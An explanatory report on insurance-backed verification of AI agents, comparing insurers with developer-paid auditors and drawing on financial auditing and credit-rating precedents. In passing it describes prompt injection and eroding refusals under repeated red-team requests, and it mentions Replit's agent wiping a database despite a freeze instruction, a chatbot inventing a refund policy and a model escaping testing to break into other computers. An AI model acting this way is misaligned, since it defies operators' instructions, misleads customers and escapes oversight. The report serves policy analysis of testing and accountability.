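# Insurance-backed third-party verification of AI systems: design, incentives and precedents

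## What verification bodies and insurers do

In insurance-backed verification of AI, an outside organisation, called a verification body, assesses an AI system or its developer against a standard, a published list of requirements specific enough for an outsider to check. An insurer then relies on the result when it agrees to pay for harm that the system causes. Much of the current activity concerns AI agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language, plan, and then act with little human oversight. They answer customers, place orders, move funds or change software.

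The voice-software company ElevenLabs sells voice agents that talk to other companies' customers about support, sales and scheduling. A business that uses such an agent wants proof that the agent will not invent a price or leak a caller's details, and wants to know who pays if it does. In a press release of 11 February, ElevenLabs (2026) announced an insurance policy covering its agents. To get it, the company put the agents through 5,835 technical tests in 14 categories of risk and earned a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC, a start-up, offers standards, audits and liability cover together. One ElevenLabs customer obtained the same certificate in four weeks for an agent that answers property inquiries at all hours.

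Customers asked for proof of insurance long before AI. Businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot show that they have the relevant cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The division of jobs

Somebody has to write the standard, and the wording decides what a later check can establish. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, use the example of a car. A weak standard requires brakes; a strong one requires the car to stop within a set distance. For an agent, the weak version requires some defence against manipulation, and the strong version sets a score that the agent must reach when testers attack it. An outsider can confirm from paperwork that a defence exists, but needs a test to find out whether it works. (Three of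 the authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, which the report discloses.)

Testing and certifying are separate jobs, though one firm may do both. The tester finds out what the system does, and the certifier decides whether that is good enough and issues the decision under its own name.

The insurer carries the loss, but another company may decide whether to offer the cover. In new lines of business, an insurer often delegates that decision to a managing general agent, a specialist firm that sets terms and signs policies on the insurer's behalf.

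Oversight of verification bodies and insurers is also split. By some estimates cited by Trout and colleagues, more than 500 firms in Britain sell AI assurance services, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. For the most advanced developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a checker's accreditation. Insurers already have supervisors. In the United States, state insurance commissioners oversee solvency and consumer protection but, CSIS notes, do not generally direct which risks insurers take on. An insurer can therefore be financially sound while relying on tests that nobody has inspected.

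### Tests, audits and certificates

A test measures how a particular system behaves. Testers might ask the property agent a thousand questions about leases and count the false answers. An audit covers the organisation. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. An auditor of the property firm would ask who is allowed to change the agent's instructions, whether anyone reads the complaints, and what the staff did the last time a test went badly.

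Good test results do not replace an audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only one component. A model may behave well in tests while its developer stores it carelessly or internally uses a less restricted version that no outsider has examined.

Audits also vary in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for companies that develop frontier models. At the lowest, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, and an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, they work mainly from direct evidence gathered over months, which can expose cherry-picked results and gaps between written policy and practice. This might cost perhaps $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to these prices. The two highest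 levels, meant to catch deliberate concealment, are not yet feasible in their view.

A certificate is a dated statement that a system or an organisation met a standard. It saves the customer from reading the evidence, but it leaves out much of the detail. It can also go out of date quickly, because a developer may change the underlying model, the agent's instructions or its access to other software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each certificate name the version and settings the auditor examined, and lapse when something important changes.

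A certificate also does not establish how risky a particular use is. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that trades on its own for a brokerage with a certified agent that summarises documents inside a law firm. The model and safeguards could be identical, but a mistake by the trading agent could cost far more, so an insurer still has to assess how the agent will be used.

### Adversarial testing

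Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. A tester might pose as a landlord, ask the property agent for a tenant's telephone number, and keep asking with new excuses. Repeated requests are worth testing because, as Trout and colleagues observe, refusals that hold at first often weaken by the tenth request. In a prompt injection attack, the tester hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, to try to make the agent follow them instead of its operator's.

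An insurer would like to know both how often an agent goes wrong and how bad the damage could get. Ordinary performance tests estimate the frequency by putting the agent in the conditions it will normally face. Adversarial tests give an idea of the severity, such as the most sensitive record someone can coax out of the agent or the largest payment they can trick it into making.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers did not find a way in with the time and access they had. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then prepare its system for only those questions. Customers can learn little from the number of tests alone. ElevenLabs announced how many tests its agents underwent, but not how many they failed.

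### How a liability policy works

A liability policy covers what the policyholder comes to owe other people, usually along with the legal costs. First-party cover is for the policyholder's own losses. If a coding agent wipes its user's database, as Replit's did despite an instruction to freeze all changes, the user has a first-party loss.

Suppose the property firm pays a premium of $20,000 for a year of liability cover, with a deductible of $25,000 and a coverage limit of $1 million. (The figures are invented.) If callers whom the agent misinformed about rents win $300,000, the firm pays the first $25,000, which is the deductible, and the insurer pays the other $275,000. If they win $3 million instead, the insurer pays $1 million, which is the limit, and the firm pays the other $2 million. The limit usually applies to the whole year, so after the smaller claim only $725,000 would remain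 for any others.

In underwriting, the insurer first decides whether to cover the firm, at what price and on what conditions. The conditions may require the firm to keep records of what the AI agent did, or to keep its certificate current. Similarly, in cyber insurance, a policyholder that misrepresents its ISO 27001 security certification or lets it lapse may face a dispute over whether the insurer must pay.

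Many current business policies cover AI through their general wording without mentioning or pricing it, which insurers call silent coverage. Insurers are starting to remove this coverage by adding exclusions, which take a kind of loss out of a policy. CSIS cites a report that state commissioners approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns insurance brokers that such exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients have not checked for them. The gap leaves room for new products, such as the separate policy on AI agents for smaller firms described in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026).

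Exclusions are easier to write than to apply. An insurer might refuse to cover errors that originate in the underlying model, which the property firm bought from someone else. After a false answer, the claims staff would then have to work out whether the model or the firm's own instructions caused it. They might run the same question through the model without those instructions, but they may never find the cause without good records from the time. The insurer therefore has an interest in the firm keeping such records.

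Insurers also pay reinsurers to take on part of their risk, which lets them sell larger policies than their own capital would support. Reinsurance matters most for correlated losses, when many customers claim at the same time because they depend on the same supplier. According to figures cited by Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

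### Why someone must be liable

A liability insurer pays only if its customer owes someone money. When Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. If the tribunal had left the passenger to bear the loss, a liability insurer would have had nothing to pay and no financial reason to care whether the chatbot was accurate.

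Liability law for AI is unsettled. American courts deciding whether a company was negligent often weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would have prevented, a test known as the Hand formula. A filter that costs $20,000 and removes a 5 per cent chance of a $1 million loss saves $50,000 on average, so leaving it out looks negligent. Trout and colleagues expect that a certificate will almost never decide such a case by itself, though the records behind it may help the defence. One ruling can also change what every similar company owes, which alters the risk on thousands of policies at once.

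Contracts also shift liability. CSIS describes how AI suppliers cap what they will pay their business customers, which passes the remaining risk to those customers and from them to consumers. An insurer that covers only the supplier may therefore lose little when customers or consumers are harmed.

### Moral hazard, adverse selection and judgment-proof firms

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. The property firm used to pay an employee to read a sample of the agent's conversations each week, but stopped once it had insurance, to save the wage. A deductible counters this by making the firm pay part of every loss. The insurer can also make the weekly reading a condition of cover.

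Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If careful firms have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim and careless firms have a 5 per cent chance, their expected losses are $10,000 and $50,000 a year. With equal numbers of each, an insurer that cannot distinguish them must charge everyone at least the average, $30,000. Careful firms find that too expensive and leave, and the insurer then loses an average of $20,000 a year on each careless firm that stays. A test that distinguished the two groups would let the insurer offer careful firms a price worth paying.

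A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of those damages does not deter it. A start-up with $2 million in assets has no more to lose from causing $10 billion of harm than from causing $10 million. It also has little reason to buy insurance against claims it could never have paid. Larger developers can pay more. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance covers up to roughly $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. But a developer that can pay a settlement of that size could still be judgment-proof against a disaster that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

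### Five questions about any design

Proposals for verifying AI differ mostly in how they hand out these jobs. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. *Who chooses the checker?* A developer with a free choice can pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues point to recurring problems in other industries that allowed this, and they want standard contract terms to make shopping around harder. An insurer, a regulator or a customer could choose instead.

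2. *Who pays it?* In a developer-pays design, the firm under examination chooses and pays its checker. Fixing the fee in advance, whatever the result, helps somewhat, but the checker may still hope for another contract or for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and business users as other sources of money. They find little evidence on how well these work and recommend none of them yet.

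3. *Who loses money if it is wrong?* A laboratory that passes a dangerous agent risks its reputation. An insurer that relied on the laboratory risks cash, which is the main reason for bringing insurers in at all. Its stake ends at the coverage limit, however, and it loses nothing on harm that the policy excludes.

4. *Who writes the standard?* A rigorous check against an undemanding list proves little. An auditor could truthfully confirm a developer's claim that it "thought about safety" before release, and the public would be no wiser. The author might be a government agency, an industry body or the company that sells the certificates. Some proposals give the task to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to assess AI systems.

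5. *Who sees the report?* Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair. An insurer wants the details in order to set a price. The policyholder's lawyers may prefer that nobody write them down, because a record of known weaknesses can become evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues see signs of this in cyber insurance, where companies have buried findings that might have helped others avoid the same kind of incident.

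## The argument for having insurers pay for safety tests

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to a group of American bills under which AI developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess them. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and leave the assessment to the insurers, who would have to pay for the harm. Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and lists no ties to insurers.

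*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Cristian Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, makes a more commercial version of the argument. Dattani, a former insurance partner at McKinsey, and Kvist founded AIUC, the start-up that certified ElevenLabs' agents. Trout was consulting for AIUC when the essay appeared. They describe a loop in which a small AI vendor needs insurance to win contracts from large companies, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Safer products attract more customers, which brings insurers more business and gives them more reason to fund standards and research. AIUC's founders call this an "incentive flywheel". Their company sells the standards, audits and cover that the loop requires, so it profits if others accept the argument.

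Put together, the two essays give an argument with four premises.

### 1. A checker that the developer pays will tend to be lenient

An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can choose among several IVOs will look for the most lenient one. Weil therefore expects competition between IVOs to lower standards, as it did among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Some proposals would also protect developers from lawsuits once they pass, which would make an easy pass more valuable.

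An example with invented figures illustrates the pressure on an auditor whose fees come from the developer. Suppose the auditor finds a serious fault in a model. If it reports the fault, there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer leaves and the auditor loses $1 million in future fees, an expected loss of $300,000. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that a regulator finds out and imposes a $2 million sanction, an expected loss of $100,000. Keeping quiet is therefore cheaper by $200,000. If the other figures stayed the same, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of detection rose above 15 per cent or the sanction rose above $6 million.

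Supporters of IVOs want the state to create that threat by revoking the licences of lenient ones. Weil answers that if a government could reliably police the IVOs, it would have much less reason to outsource the work to them. That conclusion seems too strong. In the example, the regulator needs to catch only about one hidden fault in six, which it might do by rechecking a sample of the auditors' work. It would still need people who can recognise a missed fault, but far fewer than it would need to test every model itself.

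Some developer-pays systems also work. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical goods, and the public still trusts its mark. Weil argues that this works because buyers are usually the people a product would injure, so they insist on a serious test. Much of the danger from frontier AI instead falls on outsiders. A company attacked by a model it neither built nor used could not have demanded better testing as a customer.

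That explanation weakens the premise in the market where insurers sell AI coverage today. A business that buys a voice agent suffers directly when the agent quotes the wrong price, so it has a reason to reject a lenient certificate if it can tell that the certificate is lenient. Having developers pay for checks should therefore be less of a problem for agents sold to businesses than for frontier models that could harm people other than the buyer.

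### 2. An insurer pays for the dangers it misses

Unlike an auditor, an insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the mistake in claims. But it pays only what its customer is liable for. In 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, the Institute for Law & AI criticized the draft for suggesting that insurance could make companies bear the costs of their actions without liability. Weil also wants insurance to be backed by liability, and would not give insured developers immunity from lawsuits.

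Even with full liability, the insurer's stake ends at the coverage limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for a year and is deciding whether to pay for an adversarial test. Leaving aside deductibles and legal costs, the test is worth buying if it costs less than

q × d × min(H, C)

where

- q is the chance that the test finds a fault which the developer then fixes,
- d is the resulting fall in the yearly probability of a loss,
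- H is the harm if the loss happens, and
- C is the coverage limit.

The expression min(H, C) means the smaller of H and C. Suppose q = 0.4, d = 0.02 and C = $50 million. If the harm would be at least $50 million, the test is worth 0.4 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $400,000, to the insurer. The table gives the result for other sizes of harm.

| Harm if the loss happens | Value of the test to the insurer | Value of the test to society |
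|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| $50 million | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $500 million | $400,000 | $4 million |
| $5 billion | $400,000 | $40 million |

An insurer would turn down a $1 million test that might prevent the $5 billion loss, even though society would gain forty times the test's cost. Weil made a similar point about judgment-proof developers in an earlier Noema essay. The newer essay concedes that for extreme and very unlikely catastrophes, insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor".

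Weil answers that precautions against ordinary losses, such as securing the model against theft and monitoring agents more closely, largely reduce the extreme risks too. This argument holds for faults that cause small losses as well as large ones. Weak containment is probably one such fault, since a model that can get out of its test environment may do a lot of minor damage before it does anything terrible. But a model that would help someone design a pathogen might not lead to a claim until a disaster happens, and an insurer with a $50 million limit has little financial reason to look for that kind of fault.

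The same arithmetic helps distinguish developers for whom insurance adds a lot from those for whom it adds little. An uninsured start-up with $2 million in assets can lose only those assets, so the test is worth $16,000 to it. If it buys the $50 million policy, the test is worth $400,000 to the insurer.

A developer with $2 billion in assets, by contrast, already has a $16 million reason to test when it faces a possible $5 billion loss. With the $50 million policy, that loss would still take everything the developer owns and would also cost the insurer $50 million, so their combined reason to test rises only to $16.4 million. If the developer could have paid for a loss alone, the policy adds nothing, because it only moves part of the bill to the insurer. Insurance adds a lot to the money at risk only when the limit is large compared with what the policyholder could have paid. By that standard,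 the roughly $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly holds adds little, though an insurer might still notice a danger that an overconfident developer had dismissed.

### 3. An insurer therefore wants accurate tests

Weil argues that insurers benefit from estimating risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. An insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an independent laboratory, which would then have a client that loses money if the laboratory is wrong.

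However, an insurer may make a profit without knowing which developers are dangerous. It can base each developer's premium on revenue and industry, as long as premiums cover losses on average and no rival with a better test attracts the safe developers by charging them less. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that most cyber insurance works this way, partly because customers and brokers resist intrusive checks. They expect the same pressure in AI, where systems are harder to assess and few insurers have the experts to do it.

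Trout (2026), by then working at AIUC, replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, whereas nobody could do the equivalent to a nuclear reactor when insurers first covered those. Trout also defends crude pricing, arguing that a premium that rises with the scale of deployment gives a developer a reason not to deploy recklessly, even if it gets no discount for being careful. That is a decent argument for insurance but a weaker one for insurer-funded testing, because an insurer that can make money from crude prices does not need the tests.

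Insurers can also learn about a new risk more cheaply by selling small policies and seeing who claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes this as the preferred strategy of insurers entering a new market. They can afford it as long as the policy limits are low. With the same q and d as before, a test is worth only $8,000 to an insurer that has sold a $1 million policy to a property firm with an AI agent. That will not pay for much expert time, unless one test can serve hundreds of policyholders that use the same agent. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. At that limit, the test would be worth $800,000.

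So the premise looks sound for large policies and doubtful for small ones, which insurers can more easily price by category and leave alone.

### 4. An insurer can enforce what the tests find

An insurer has money at risk until the policy ends, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after an auditor would have delivered a report and left. It can also make further cover conditional on the developer fixing problems. Weil suggests yearly policies that cover the developer as a whole, not a particular model. Ordinary updates would go ahead under the existing policy, but a new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it, would lead the insurer to reconsider the risk and the price. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be more transparent.

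According to Trout, businesses typically pay between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the coverage limit for technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers losses that a technology supplier's mistakes cause its customers. For a $50 million limit, the premium is between $150,000 and $1.5 million a year, so a 20 per cent discount would save between $30,000 and $300,000 a year. A developer that expects to lose several million dollars by delaying a release would ignore a saving of that size.

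Refusing cover is a stronger threat, but only against a company that needs it. The small vendor in AIUC's loop needs it because its customers ask for proof of insurance. A company the size of Google or Microsoft can insure itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns. Insurers have the least leverage over some of the developers whose models could do the most damage, which is one reason Weil wants to make insurance compulsory.

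Insurers can also lose customers, though Weil raises this problem only for IVOs. Suppose an insurer, rather than the auditor in the earlier example, finds the fault. If it insists on a repair, there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer moves to a less strict competitor, which would cost the insurer $1 million in future profit, an expected loss of $300,000. If it doesn't insist and leaves the premium unchanged, the fault adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a claim. With a $50 million policy limit, that costs the insurer $1 million a year on average, so it should insist. With a $5 million limit, it costs only $100,000 a year, so the insurer is better off not insisting.

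In the second case the insurer faces the same sums as the developer-paid auditor. The two incentives balance at a policy limit of $15 million. These figures are invented, and a real insurer could also raise the price or exclude the risk. But having an insurer choose and pay the checker makes the checking strict only if the policy limit is large compared with the profit from keeping the customer happy.

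### Whether insurance makes policyholders careless

Moral hazard is a more basic worry than how insurers compare with auditors. If a developer takes less care because it has insurance, the insurer's tests may only offset that loss of care.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurance can reduce moral hazard as well as create it. They start from the premise that regulators and courts often lack information. An agency inspects a small sample of what companies do, and a court sees only the disputes that people bring to it. But an insurer has to assess risk to set prices, and it loses money if it gets the assessment wrong.

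They give two reasons for an insurer to go further and reduce the risk. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money on every covered loss the customer avoids. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals.

According to a condensed version of the article, published by the Cato Institute, product liability insurers review designs, manufacturing controls and warning labels, and pollution insurers send engineers to look at how a landfill handles its waste. Insurers also turn vague legal duties, such as taking due care, into specific policy requirements, such as which equipment to install.

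An insurer can encourage safety measures that too few of its customers would buy on their own. Hidden tracking devices, for example, make stealing any car riskier because thieves cannot tell which cars have one. Most of that benefit goes to other people, so too few owners buy the device. An insurer that covers many of those cars gains from the general fall in theft, and may offer a discount of 20 per cent to owners who fit one. AI safety research has a similar problem, because competitors can copy a better safeguard that one developer paid to find.

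Ben-Shahar and Logue offer more examples than measurements, but they cite some direct evidence that workplaces, especially large ones, became safer when insurers tied an employer's premium to its injury record. Trout adds that American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the states had made employers clearly liable and insurers' safety engineers had started work. But machinery and working practices changed for many reasons over those two decades, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers. Ben-Shahar and Logue also say that insurers' incentives will sometimes differ from society's.

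#### The case against

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz use the term "regulation thesis" for the idea that insurers can stand in for regulators. They think it is badly overstated. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) say their evidence shows that insurers have a net negative effect on loss prevention.

Part of the dispute is about which baseline to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of firms would have 100 accidents a year without insurance. With insurance they become careless and have 130, and then the insurer's inspections bring the number down to 110. The insurer can truthfully report that its inspections prevented 20 accidents, but there are still 10 more than there would have been without insurance. According to Abraham and Schwarcz, most of what insurers do about risk is to reduce the extra risk that insurance itself creates.

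They also explain why insurers tend to stop there. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer at renewal to a competitor that spent nothing and offers a lower price now that the customer is safer. Likewise, if an insurer pays for an AI test and the developer fixes the fault it finds, the benefit may last for years, but the insurer can count on it only until the policy expires. A customer that has become safe enough may also stop buying insurance.

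Avraham and Porat argue that an insurer can cut its costs by preventing an accident, but also by denying the claim or helping its customer avoid paying the victim. Only prevention makes anyone safer. An insurer that learns of a dangerous fault from an accurate test can demand a repair, or it can exclude that kind of loss from coverage and let the developer carry on. Insurers may even have reasons not to look for faults, since one that takes on responsibility for safety can become liable itself when an accident happens. Insurers that cover company directors also avoid giving them safety advice, because a director who knew about a risk is easier to sue.

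Avraham and Porat also argue that insurers as a group want the world to stay fairly risky, since nobody would buy insurance in a safe one. Other scholars dispute this, and even if it is true, a single insurer may still adopt a profitable safety measure. The critics also make exceptions that matter for AI. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses, and AIUC, for one, works only on AI. Avraham and Porat accept that insurers try to prevent extreme correlated losses, which could bankrupt them. AI could produce such losses because most products rely on a handful of models.

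#### When the insurer's efforts outweigh the lost care

Trout tries to work out when each side is right. Trout did the research before joining AIUC, with funding from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The article starts with the care a company would take under ideal conditions, then makes three adjustments. Competition, limited assets and overconfidence lower the level of care. Insurance lowers it further, by an amount that depends mainly on the coverage limit. The insurer's inspections, prices and conditions raise it again.

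If ideal care scores 100, an uninsured developer in a hurry might score 60. (These numbers are illustrative; Trout uses none.) Suppose buying insurance makes the developer less careful, and its score falls to 50. If the insurer's demands then raise the score to 75, insurance has raised care by 15 points overall. If they raise it only to 55, everyone would have been safer without the policy. For a developer already at 100, insurance could only reduce care.

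The room for improvement is therefore largest where companies are careless to begin with. Trout thinks frontier AI is such an industry. Developers are racing for a market that may reward only a few winners, and a big enough disaster would cost more than they own. One company's accident could also ruin every developer's reputation, yet each would rather let the others pay to prevent it.

Insurers are more likely to achieve this improvement with a few large customers, because they put more work into them than into thousands of small ones. They do better when the law assigns liability clearly and strictly, because it is then harder for lawyers to defeat a claim and prevention becomes the better investment. They do worse when claims arrive decades after the mistake, as with asbestos, since the underwriter who set the price may have left by then. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general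 ones, and mutuals do best, because their owners are the companies that would benefit from fewer losses.

Trout's evidence fits this pattern but is thin. Drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer still. Insurance appears to help with large spills and leaking storage tanks, but for frequent, minor pollution it has at best a weak benefit and sometimes seems to make things worse. Trout found few studies that could establish how different kinds of policyholder would have behaved without insurance, and does not estimate the size of the effect for AI.

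Trout's conclusion raises doubts about the policies now on sale and about part of Weil's case. Weil thinks insurers are the right verifiers for harms that are reasonably likely and that private money can cover. Trout expects insurers to add least when a product does small, frequent harm to its own users, such as a chatbot giving a consumer slightly bad advice, because customers and reputation already push the seller to be careful. Insurers could add most when a rare disaster hits outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and breaking into other companies' computers.

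Weil and Trout disagree less than they seem to, because both arguments depend on the policy's limit. Weil is right that the risk of a catastrophe costing far more than the limit will hardly affect what an insurer does. Trout wants limits high enough to cover some catastrophes in full, and suggests $2 billion or more for each of the leading developers. At a $2 billion limit, the test that was worth $400,000 to the insurer would be worth $16 million. But after talking to insurers, Trout expects the ordinary market to fail at limits much above $500 million.

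## Financial auditing and credit ratings: checkers paid by the firms they check

Weil's objection to letting AI developers hire their own verifiers draws on the record of finance, where for decades public companies have paid the auditors who examine their accounts and borrowers have paid the agencies that rate their debt. Auditing failed conspicuously in 2001 and credit rating in 2008, but the reforms that followed mostly left these payment arrangements in place. The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment that changed both for the pollution auditors of factories in western India.

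### What auditors check, and why the company pays

A company's managers draw up its accounts, and an outside accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Ronen (2003), in *Financial Statement Insurance*, divides the auditors' work into two parts. They confirm that the records are right, for example by counting the goods in a warehouse or asking customers what they owe. They also judge whether the managers' valuations are reasonable, such as their estimate of how much of the money customers owe will be paid.

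Auditors now find it harder to check the value of a company's assets. Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, explains that fifty years earlier a typical company owned mostly goods, machinery and money owed by customers. By the time the auditors finished, the company had sold most of the goods and most of the customers had paid, so the auditors could compare the estimates with the results. The values of many modern assets depend on forecasts. In late 2000 the energy company Enron set up a partnership around a venture with the video chain Blockbuster and valued it at $124.8 million, based on its own projections. An auditor could not check that figure by counting anything, so one who wanted to keep the client could easily accept it.

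Audits are meant to protect shareholders, but thousands of scattered shareholders cannot easily hire an auditor, and each would rather let the others pay. If the company pays, they all share the cost. However, according to Ronen, managers in effect decided whom to hire and for how much, even though shareholders voted on the choice of auditor. Auditors therefore depended on the people whose figures they were checking.

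### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after a series of corrections to its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. According to *Put your money where your audit is*, a 2006 article on reforming British audits, Andersen's Houston office earned $25 million a year from auditing Enron. Andersen earned about as much again from selling Enron consulting and other services.

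Ronen thinks the audit fees were enough of a temptation, though many critics blamed the consulting. If the Houston office expected to keep Enron as a client for another ten years, and discounted future income at 8 per cent a year, the audit fees alone were worth about $168 million to it. That sum was small for Andersen worldwide compared with the value of its reputation, but very large for the Houston partners, who dealt with Enron's managers and would have had to say no to them.

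In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. An auditor can lose its whole business over one client, but that risk did not make Andersen strict enough.

Ronen argues that lawsuits deter auditors less than they might because much of what shareholders recover when they sue over false accounts comes from the company they own. They are partly paying themselves, minus the lawyers' fees. Enron was not an isolated case. The number of American companies correcting their published accounts rose from about 50 a year in the early 1990s to well over 200 in 2001, and most of the prominent failures involved the largest and most respected audit firms.

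### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act made an audit committee of independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor at each listed company. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit public companies, re-examines a selection of their audits, and can fine them. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot threaten to switch to another inspector.

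The company still pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, as Duflo and colleagues note. Ronen also thought the limits on consulting could backfire, because auditors would know less about their clients' systems but would still want to keep the audit fees.

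The PCAOB's inspections give a rough idea of how well this works. Their most serious category, Part I.A, covers audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows the share of inspected audits in that category at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), and the latest come from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

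| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The rate in 2025 was higher at the next two, smaller firms that Flook lists, at 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton. These percentages may not represent all audits, because inspectors pick many audits that look risky. The PCAOB (2026) also cautions, in its report on Deloitte, which had three serious cases among 64 audits, that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Still, two decades after the reform, a quarter of the Big Four audits that inspectors examined lacked the evidence to support them.

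The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the rate would have been 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued, and criticises the PCAOB for not explaining the much larger fall. In October, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on a staff study that found improvement across a broad range of firms.

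But the inspectors had changed too. The PCAOB had survived an attempt to abolish it, then lost 9 per cent of its budget and about 5 per cent of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* says the results came from a "mostly reconstituted board and inspection program". Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the penalties the PCAOB imposed fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million. The results at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors were still finding faults. But better audits and gentler inspections would both lower the rate, so the rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

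Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB. It would share the PCAOB's weakness, because it could be strict only as long as governments allowed it.

### Rating agencies and rating shopping

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. In the 1970s the large agencies began charging the borrowers, or issuers, instead, partly because investors could easily share ratings with others who had not paid. Regulators had meanwhile written ratings into the rules on what banks and other institutions could hold, so issuers needed ratings to sell their bonds.

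Before 2008, banks were turning large pools of mortgages into bonds. A bank could show a planned bond to several rating agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous. This is called rating shopping, and it misleads investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond has a 2 per cent chance of default, and three agencies estimate 1, 2 and 3 per cent. Their average is correct, but if the bank publishes only the lowest estimate, investors think the bond is half as risky as it is. An agency that notices why it keeps losing business then has a reason to lower its estimates.

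Honest estimates differ more when something is harder to assess, so a customer gains more by shopping around. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors of AI systems use different scoring rules, procedures and ideas of what counts as a dangerous capability. A developer free to choose among them could get a flattering result even if every assessor were honest.

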